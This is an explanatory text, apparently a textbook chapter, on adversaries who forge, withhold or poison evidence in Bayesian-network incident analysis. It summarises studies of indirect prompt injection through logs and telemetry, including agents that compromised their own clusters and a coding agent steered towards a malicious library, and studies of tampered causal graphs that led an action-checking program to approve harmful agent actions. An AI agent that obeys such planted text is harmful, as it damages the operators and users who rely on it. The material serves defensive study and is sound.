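A false flag is forged evidence about who carried out an attack. Suppose a group's own software turns up in 90 per cent of its attacks and 10 per cent of everyone else's. If other attackers can plant a copy in 80 per cent of theirs, finding it is only weak evidence that the group was responsible. Even a successful false flag need not stop the company from finding the factor that allowed the attack, because it has to close the same security hole whoever used it.

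Collecting more signs from the same log doesn't help much. Three independent messages that each favour a fault by nine to one would together favour it by 729 to one. But an attacker who controls the log can forge all three. If that happens in 80 per cent of attacks, all three messages appear in about 80 per cent of attacks and only 73 per cent of faults, so together they slightly favour an attack. A Bayesian network can avoid counting one forgery as three independent pieces of evidence by including a node for whether the attacker controls the log, with an arrow from it to each message.

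### Logs that attackers help to write

Attackers can sometimes put text in a log without breaking into it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that whoever sends a request to a cloud service chooses the file names and other text in the request, and an accurate log copies that text. If a language model reads the log, the planted text can work as an indirect prompt injection.

Misleading telemetry (automatically collected logs and measurements) has already fooled AI agents that manage computer systems. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), researchers planted it through crafted requests, and the agents responded by compromising their own clusters of machines. A filter based on the telemetry's structure blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance. Such a filter can remove suspicious text but would presumably let through a false number in the right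 format.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that chooses software libraries by their past success. An attacker sends false reports that secure libraries failed and a malicious one worked, and the agent starts recommending the malicious one. The paper suggests comparing the events that users' machines sent with those that arrived, and checking whether a single customer accounts for most of a tool's reported failures. Both checks are easy to run, but the first misses reports that the sender made up, and an attacker with many accounts can evade the second.

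Analysts can also check whether measurements, logs and records of individual requests are consistent. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes scoring how much these sources disagree, with an alarm threshold set on clean data, and warns that correlated sensors may give matching but wrong readings. Agreement is strong evidence only if the attacker could not have written to all the sources.

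### Records from an independent source

If the attacker cannot write to a source, evidence from that source keeps its full weight. For example, evidence from a second recorder that the attacker cannot write to, with the same error rates as the original log, would still favour a fault by nine to one.

*HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much independent records help when an intruder wipes or forges logs. Its program, which doesn't use a Bayesian network, reconstructs the intruder's steps. A language model proposes missing steps, and fixed rules check each one against surviving records from other sources. Each step without a matching record adds to a running penalty, and less plausible steps add more. When the penalty exceeds a limit, the program stops and reports that the evidence is insufficient.

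The table shows results, in per cent, on one public data set. For every row except the last, the researchers removed 30 per cent of the logs. The forged records made up 5 per cent of a machine's daily network records.

| Further interference | Reconstructed steps that were correct | True steps found | Investigations stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 81.5 | 15.3 |
| Forged network records | 81.7 | 80.4 | 17.1 |
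| Half of one source's process records deleted | 80.8 | 47.2 | 68.5 |
| Forged records, and 30% of process records deleted | 76.1 | 60.4 | 49.2 |
| 70% of logs removed instead of 30% | 84.0 | 27.3 | 95.7 |

When records were missing, as they would be if an adversary deleted them, the program found fewer steps but usually stopped the investigation. Forged records made more of its steps wrong but hardly increased the number of investigations it stopped, because a forged record fills a gap that would otherwise count as missing evidence. The published rule accepts a proposed network connection if a single surviving record matches it. Requiring matches in two independent sources would make forgery harder, but the program would then reject real steps that only one source recorded.

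The method works only if at least one independent source survives. An intruder who controls the operating system's kernel can erase several sources at once, after which the program can only stop. The method costs about 19 cents per investigation, excluding the cost of the independent recording.

### A few false records can change a learned graph

An attacker with access to the training data can mislead every later investigation that uses the network. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in the Context of Bayesian Networks*, Alsuwat and colleagues showed that this takes few records. They simulated 20,000 patients from the Chest Clinic network, a standard teaching example with eight variables, and learned a graph with the PC algorithm. They then contaminated the data by hand until PC made a particular mistake.

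| Change to the learned graph | Contaminated cases |
|---|---|
| Add a link between smoking and breathlessness | 67 |
| Add a link between smoking and "tuberculosis or lung cancer" | 21 |
| Add a link between a visit to Asia and "tuberculosis or lung cancer" | 7 |
| Add a link between bronchitis and lung cancer | 7 |
| Add a link between tuberculosis and lung cancer | 4 |
| Remove the link between a visit to Asia and tuberculosis | 3 |

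Even the hardest change required only a third of one per cent of the data. The easiest required three cases, because few patients provide evidence for the link between visiting Asia and tuberculosis. In the standard version of the network, 1% of patients have visited Asia and 5% of those have tuberculosis, which is about ten patients in 20,000.

An adversary can create a false link between two causes by adding a few false sessions to the data. About 5 in 10,000 of the assistant's sessions contain both an injected instruction and a faulty update. Adding five false sessions with both would make the association significant in a chi-squared test at the 5 per cent level. PC would then keep the link between the two causes, fail to recognise abnormal output as their common effect, and leave every link in the graph without a direction. With a stricter level of 0.1 per cent, the adversary would still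 need only eight false sessions, and PC would miss more of the real links.

### Finding the false records

Alsuwat and colleagues also tested a two-layer defence. The first layer adds each new batch of data to the trusted data, relearns the graph, and sends the batch for inspection if the graph has changed. This catches an attacker who sends all the false records at once.

An attacker can also spread the false cases over several batches of data. The researchers divided the data into 12,000 trusted cases and four later batches of 2,000, and spread the same total number of false cases across the later batches. All six attacks still succeeded. In three of them, the final batch contained no false cases, so a defender who inspected only the batch that changed the graph would have found nothing wrong.

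The second layer therefore compares each new case with the trusted network, using a conflict measure:

conflict = log₂ [P(v₁) × … × P(vₙ) / P(v₁, …, vₙ)]

The numerator is the probability of the case if its values were unrelated, and the denominator is its probability under the network. A positive result means the values fit together worse than unrelated values would, and the case is sent for inspection. This layer found conflicting cases in the gradual attacks that the first layer had missed.

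Many genuine cases also conflict with a correct network. In the assistant example, the conflict measure is positive whenever a cause is present but the output is normal, and whenever the output is abnormal with neither cause present. This happens in about 326 of every 10,000 clean sessions, far more than the handful of false sessions an attacker needs. Inspecting them all would take a lot of work, and discarding them would be worse, because the network would then wrongly learn that injected instructions and faulty updates always produce abnormal output.

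An attacker can also avoid conflict by preserving the associations between variables. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) describes attackers who use a Bayesian network to generate false traffic records that do this. They targeted a traffic classifier rather than a learned graph, but such records should be hard to detect with a test that looks for broken associations. An attacker who wants to change the graph has less freedom, because the false records must alter at least one association.

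*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) offers a more optimistic result, claiming to prove that any effective poisoning of a data set can be effectively detected. The proof depends on the paper's own definition of poisoning. Even if the result holds for learned graphs, detecting the poisoning doesn't restore the true graph.

### Withholding true records

Digital signatures stop an attacker from altering records or inventing new ones, but not from holding some back. Suppose a supplier wants to hide that its overloaded server slows down a web page. In the full data, 40 per cent of records show both an overload and a slow page, 40 per cent show neither, 10 per cent show only an overload, and 10 per cent show only a slow page. The supplier passes on all the records that show only one of the two, a quarter of those that show both, and a quarter of those that show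 neither. The four combinations are now equally common, so overload and slowness look unrelated, although every remaining record is genuine.

In *Deception by Omission* (2023), Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues developed this method and a second one that trains a neural network to choose which values to hide. In each experiment, they tried to remove one true arrow from the learned graph.

The neural network worked best. In a simulation with three variables, it hid 27 per cent of all values and removed the arrow in every run, even when the analyst used a version of PC, for which the researchers had not designed the attack. Hiding the same amount at random never removed it. On a biological data set with 853 records and 11 variables, it hid 14 per cent of the values. It then removed the arrow in 70 to 100 per cent of runs, compared with 15 to 65 per cent for random hiding. (These ranges leave out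 one version of PC, which lost the arrow either way.)

The simpler method was less convincing. In a simulation with six variables, it hid 70 per cent of the values of the two variables it targeted. This succeeded every time against one learning method, but hiding values at random often succeeded too. A version of PC kept the arrow in 95 per cent of runs.

Withholding data therefore takes far more interference than the three to 67 false cases used in the Chest Clinic experiments, but it may still go unnoticed where gaps are common. Numbering the signed records consecutively would reveal how many are missing, but not their contents. Koyuncu and colleagues leave defences as an open question. A follow-up paper, *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies using Adversarial Missingness Attacks* (2024), describes attacks on three common ways of handling gaps: dropping incomplete records, filling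 gaps with averages, and predicting the missing values. The defences it tested, which estimate how much each record is worth to the model, were ineffective.

An adversary can also mislead the analysis by repeating true records. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) presents attacks that steer a posterior towards a chosen result by deleting and copying genuine observations, while barely changing other conclusions. The earlier example, which combined an expert's estimate with three incidents, gave a 0.34 probability of an attack. Ten extra copies of the one technical failure would lower it to 0.19. Signed serial numbers would expose the copies with little extra work, unless the attacker can also obtain new numbers for them.

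### Robust learning and bounds

Robust learning methods limit the influence of false data, but they rely on assumptions about what the adversary can do. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) distinguishes an adversary who can only add data from a stronger one who sees the data first and can also remove or modify them. In both cases, the adversary controls a limited fraction of the data.

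That fraction is a serious problem when attacks are rare. For example, 100 of 10,000 sessions might contain injected instructions, and an adversary may have modified 1 per cent of all sessions, which is also 100. The data would then fit almost any claim about what injected instructions do, and no learning method could remove that uncertainty without further information.

Tests with random errors don't show whether a method can withstand an attacker. For example, *CausalArena* (2026), a benchmark for methods that learn causal graphs, includes data with about 2.5 per cent of the entries distorted or 5 per cent missing, but the program that selects those entries isn't designed to produce a particular wrong graph. The experiments by Koyuncu and colleagues show how much more damage missing entries can do when they are carefully chosen.

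Reporting a range is more honest. Suppose 80 of 100 attacked sessions had abnormal output, and up to 10 of the 100 may be forged. If 10 are forged, the remaining 90 include 70 to 80 abnormal outputs, so the true rate is between 0.78 and 0.89. For a combination of causes that occurred only five times, a few possible forgeries would make the range too wide to be useful.

Kim (2026), in *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation*, works out such ranges for estimates of an average causal effect. The analyst lists the false records that would pass routine checks and limits how many can come from each source. The audit then finds the largest shift an attacker could cause. If the statistical models behind the estimate stay fixed, the answer is exact:

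largest shift from k added records = (sum of the k largest permitted gains) / (n + k)

where n is the number of original records and a record's gain measures how strongly it pulls the estimate in the attacker's direction. The most dangerous records are unusual ones. To compare like with like, the method gives a large weight to, say, an attacked session of a kind that attackers rarely target.

In Kim's illustration, the true effect is 0.5, and adding two well-chosen records makes the estimate negative if the models stay fixed. If the analyst refits the models to the enlarged data, four records are needed. Kim also proves an upper bound on how far the estimate can shift when the models are refitted. The actual shift never exceeded this bound in 750 tests, but the bound was typically about 10,000 times too large even in the most favourable setting. The exact calculation and a separate approximation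 for refitting are much more useful. None of these methods can show whether poisoning has already happened, and all of them assume that the causal graph is correct.

### Changing how the system works

An attacker can change the system itself instead of corrupting its records. Suppose an intruder at a water plant repeatedly raises the flow into a tank and opens the drain enough to increase the outflow by nearly the same amount. The level hardly moves, so inflow and level look unrelated in the data. PC removes the line between them in its first round of tests and never checks whether they are related at a fixed drain setting. The deliberate cancellation violates the faithfulness assumption. If the intruder later closes the drain and the tank overflows, the learned graph will wrongly exclude the inflow as a cause.

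The intruder can also stop the alarm from depending on the attack by disabling the company's detector. While the detector works normally, the probability of an attack when there is no alarm is about 0.001. If attackers can disable it in half of their attacks, that probability rises to about 0.006, so the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that there is no attack.

Fitting the network to older data helps only if the data come from before the tampering. Otherwise the analyst will treat the altered mechanism as normal. Engineers can check the mechanism more directly by intervening, for example by briefly closing the drain or sending the detector a harmless test instruction. These tests interrupt normal work, and an attacker who can predict them may restore the system before each one, so engineers should run them at irregular times.

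### Editing the graph itself

Some systems store a causal graph that experts drew, and an attacker could edit it. *Who Verifies the Graph?* (Rovai, 2026) tests this attack on CIVeX, Rovai's own program for checking the actions an AI agent proposes. CIVeX uses the graph to decide which variables to hold fixed, estimates the action's effect from past data, and approves the action if the effect is very probably not harmful. Each decision has a certificate recording the reasoning. If the graph shows a hidden common cause that would bias the estimate, CIVeX asks for a randomised experiment or makes no decision.

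With the correct graph, CIVeX carried out no harmful actions in a simulated benchmark of 1,050 cases. When the link representing a hidden common cause was removed, it carried out harmful actions in 15.3 per cent of cases. In a second benchmark, reversing one arrow raised the rate of harmful actions from zero to 48.9 per cent, and every action CIVeX carried out was harmful. All the certificates were internally valid because the reasoning followed correctly from the graph, even though the graph was wrong.

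A reversed arrow can make a useful action look harmful when the action has two opposing effects. Suppose restarting a server slows it briefly but also clears a backlog, which speeds it up by more. If the arrow from restart to backlog is reversed, the analysis treats the backlog as a cause of the restart and holds it fixed. It then measures only the slowdown and misses the larger speedup.

Rovai's defence compares the estimate in a certificate with the result of a randomised experiment. It raised 2 false alarms in 555 checks when the graph was correct. The table shows what the defence required when the graph omitted a hidden cause.

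| Graph | Decisions checked | Experiments | Harmful actions carried out | Beneficial actions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | None | 741 | 0% | 28.1% |
| Hidden cause missing | None | 0 | 15.3% | 97.1% |
| Hidden cause missing | Approvals | 127 | 0% | 98.0% |
| Hidden cause missing | Approvals and rejections | 741 | 0% | 28.1% |

Preventing harm took 127 experiments, and recovering the beneficial actions took another 614. Some beneficial actions were lost even with the correct graph, because about 30 per cent of actions had no safe experiment available. The experimental results must also be analysed without the suspect graph. When the graph with the reversed arrow was used to analyse randomised data, it still led to harmful actions in 34.6 per cent of cases, whereas comparing the average results with and without the action led to none.

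When investigators mistake an attack for a technical failure, they usually close the case. Nobody then has a reason to look into it again, so the mistake may never come to light. A company could reopen a random sample of cases closed as technical failures and test them as thoroughly as suspected attacks.

### Experiments under the investigator's control

Rerunning the assistant with and without an injected instruction also protects against strategic timing, because the investigator decides which runs receive the instruction. Forged production logs matter less too, as long as the test copy keeps its own records. The reruns can take thousands of model calls.

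An attacker can still interfere if the rerun depends on anything the attacker controls. For example, a malicious web page could serve its hidden text to customers and a harmless version to the investigator. The investigator should replay a saved copy of the page the assistant originally read. If the attacker changed the production system itself, a clean test copy will lack the change and may not fail. That would suggest, but not prove, that something in the production system contributed to the failure.

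### Modelling the attacker's choice

All these defences treat the attacker's behaviour as given. An influence diagram models it as a choice by adding decisions and their payoffs to a Bayesian network. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender works out what the attacker would choose under each plausible set of goals and beliefs, then weights each choice by the probability of the goals and beliefs behind it.

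Suppose, for illustration, that each session has one potential attacker, who gains 1 by escaping detection and loses L by being caught. If investigators catch a share c of attacks, attacking pays when

(1 − c) × 1 > c × L

or L < (1 − c) / c. Investigators normally catch two attackers out of three, so attacking pays only if L is below 0.5. During a faulty update they blame the update and catch one in six, so attacking pays if L is below 5. If the company considers every value of L between 0 and 50 equally likely, the probability of an attack is 0.01 in normal times and 0.10 during a faulty update. These are the figures from the timing example, now derived from the attacker's incentives.

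The model can also predict how attackers will respond to a new policy. If the company investigates faulty updates more thoroughly and catches half of the attackers, attacking is worthwhile only if L is below 1, and the probability of an attack during a faulty update falls to 0.02. The stricter policy therefore lowers the correct probability of an attack, given the same evidence of abnormal output and a confirmed fault, from 0.20 to 0.04.

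This approach is weak because its answer depends on guesses about unknown attackers. For example, if L ranged from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 50, the 0.20 would become 0.69. None of the experiments described above tests such a model against the choices of real attackers. A company could collect some evidence by randomly varying how thoroughly it investigates faulty updates and recording whether attacks become rarer. This would work only if attackers notice the difference and the company can find the attacks afterwards.
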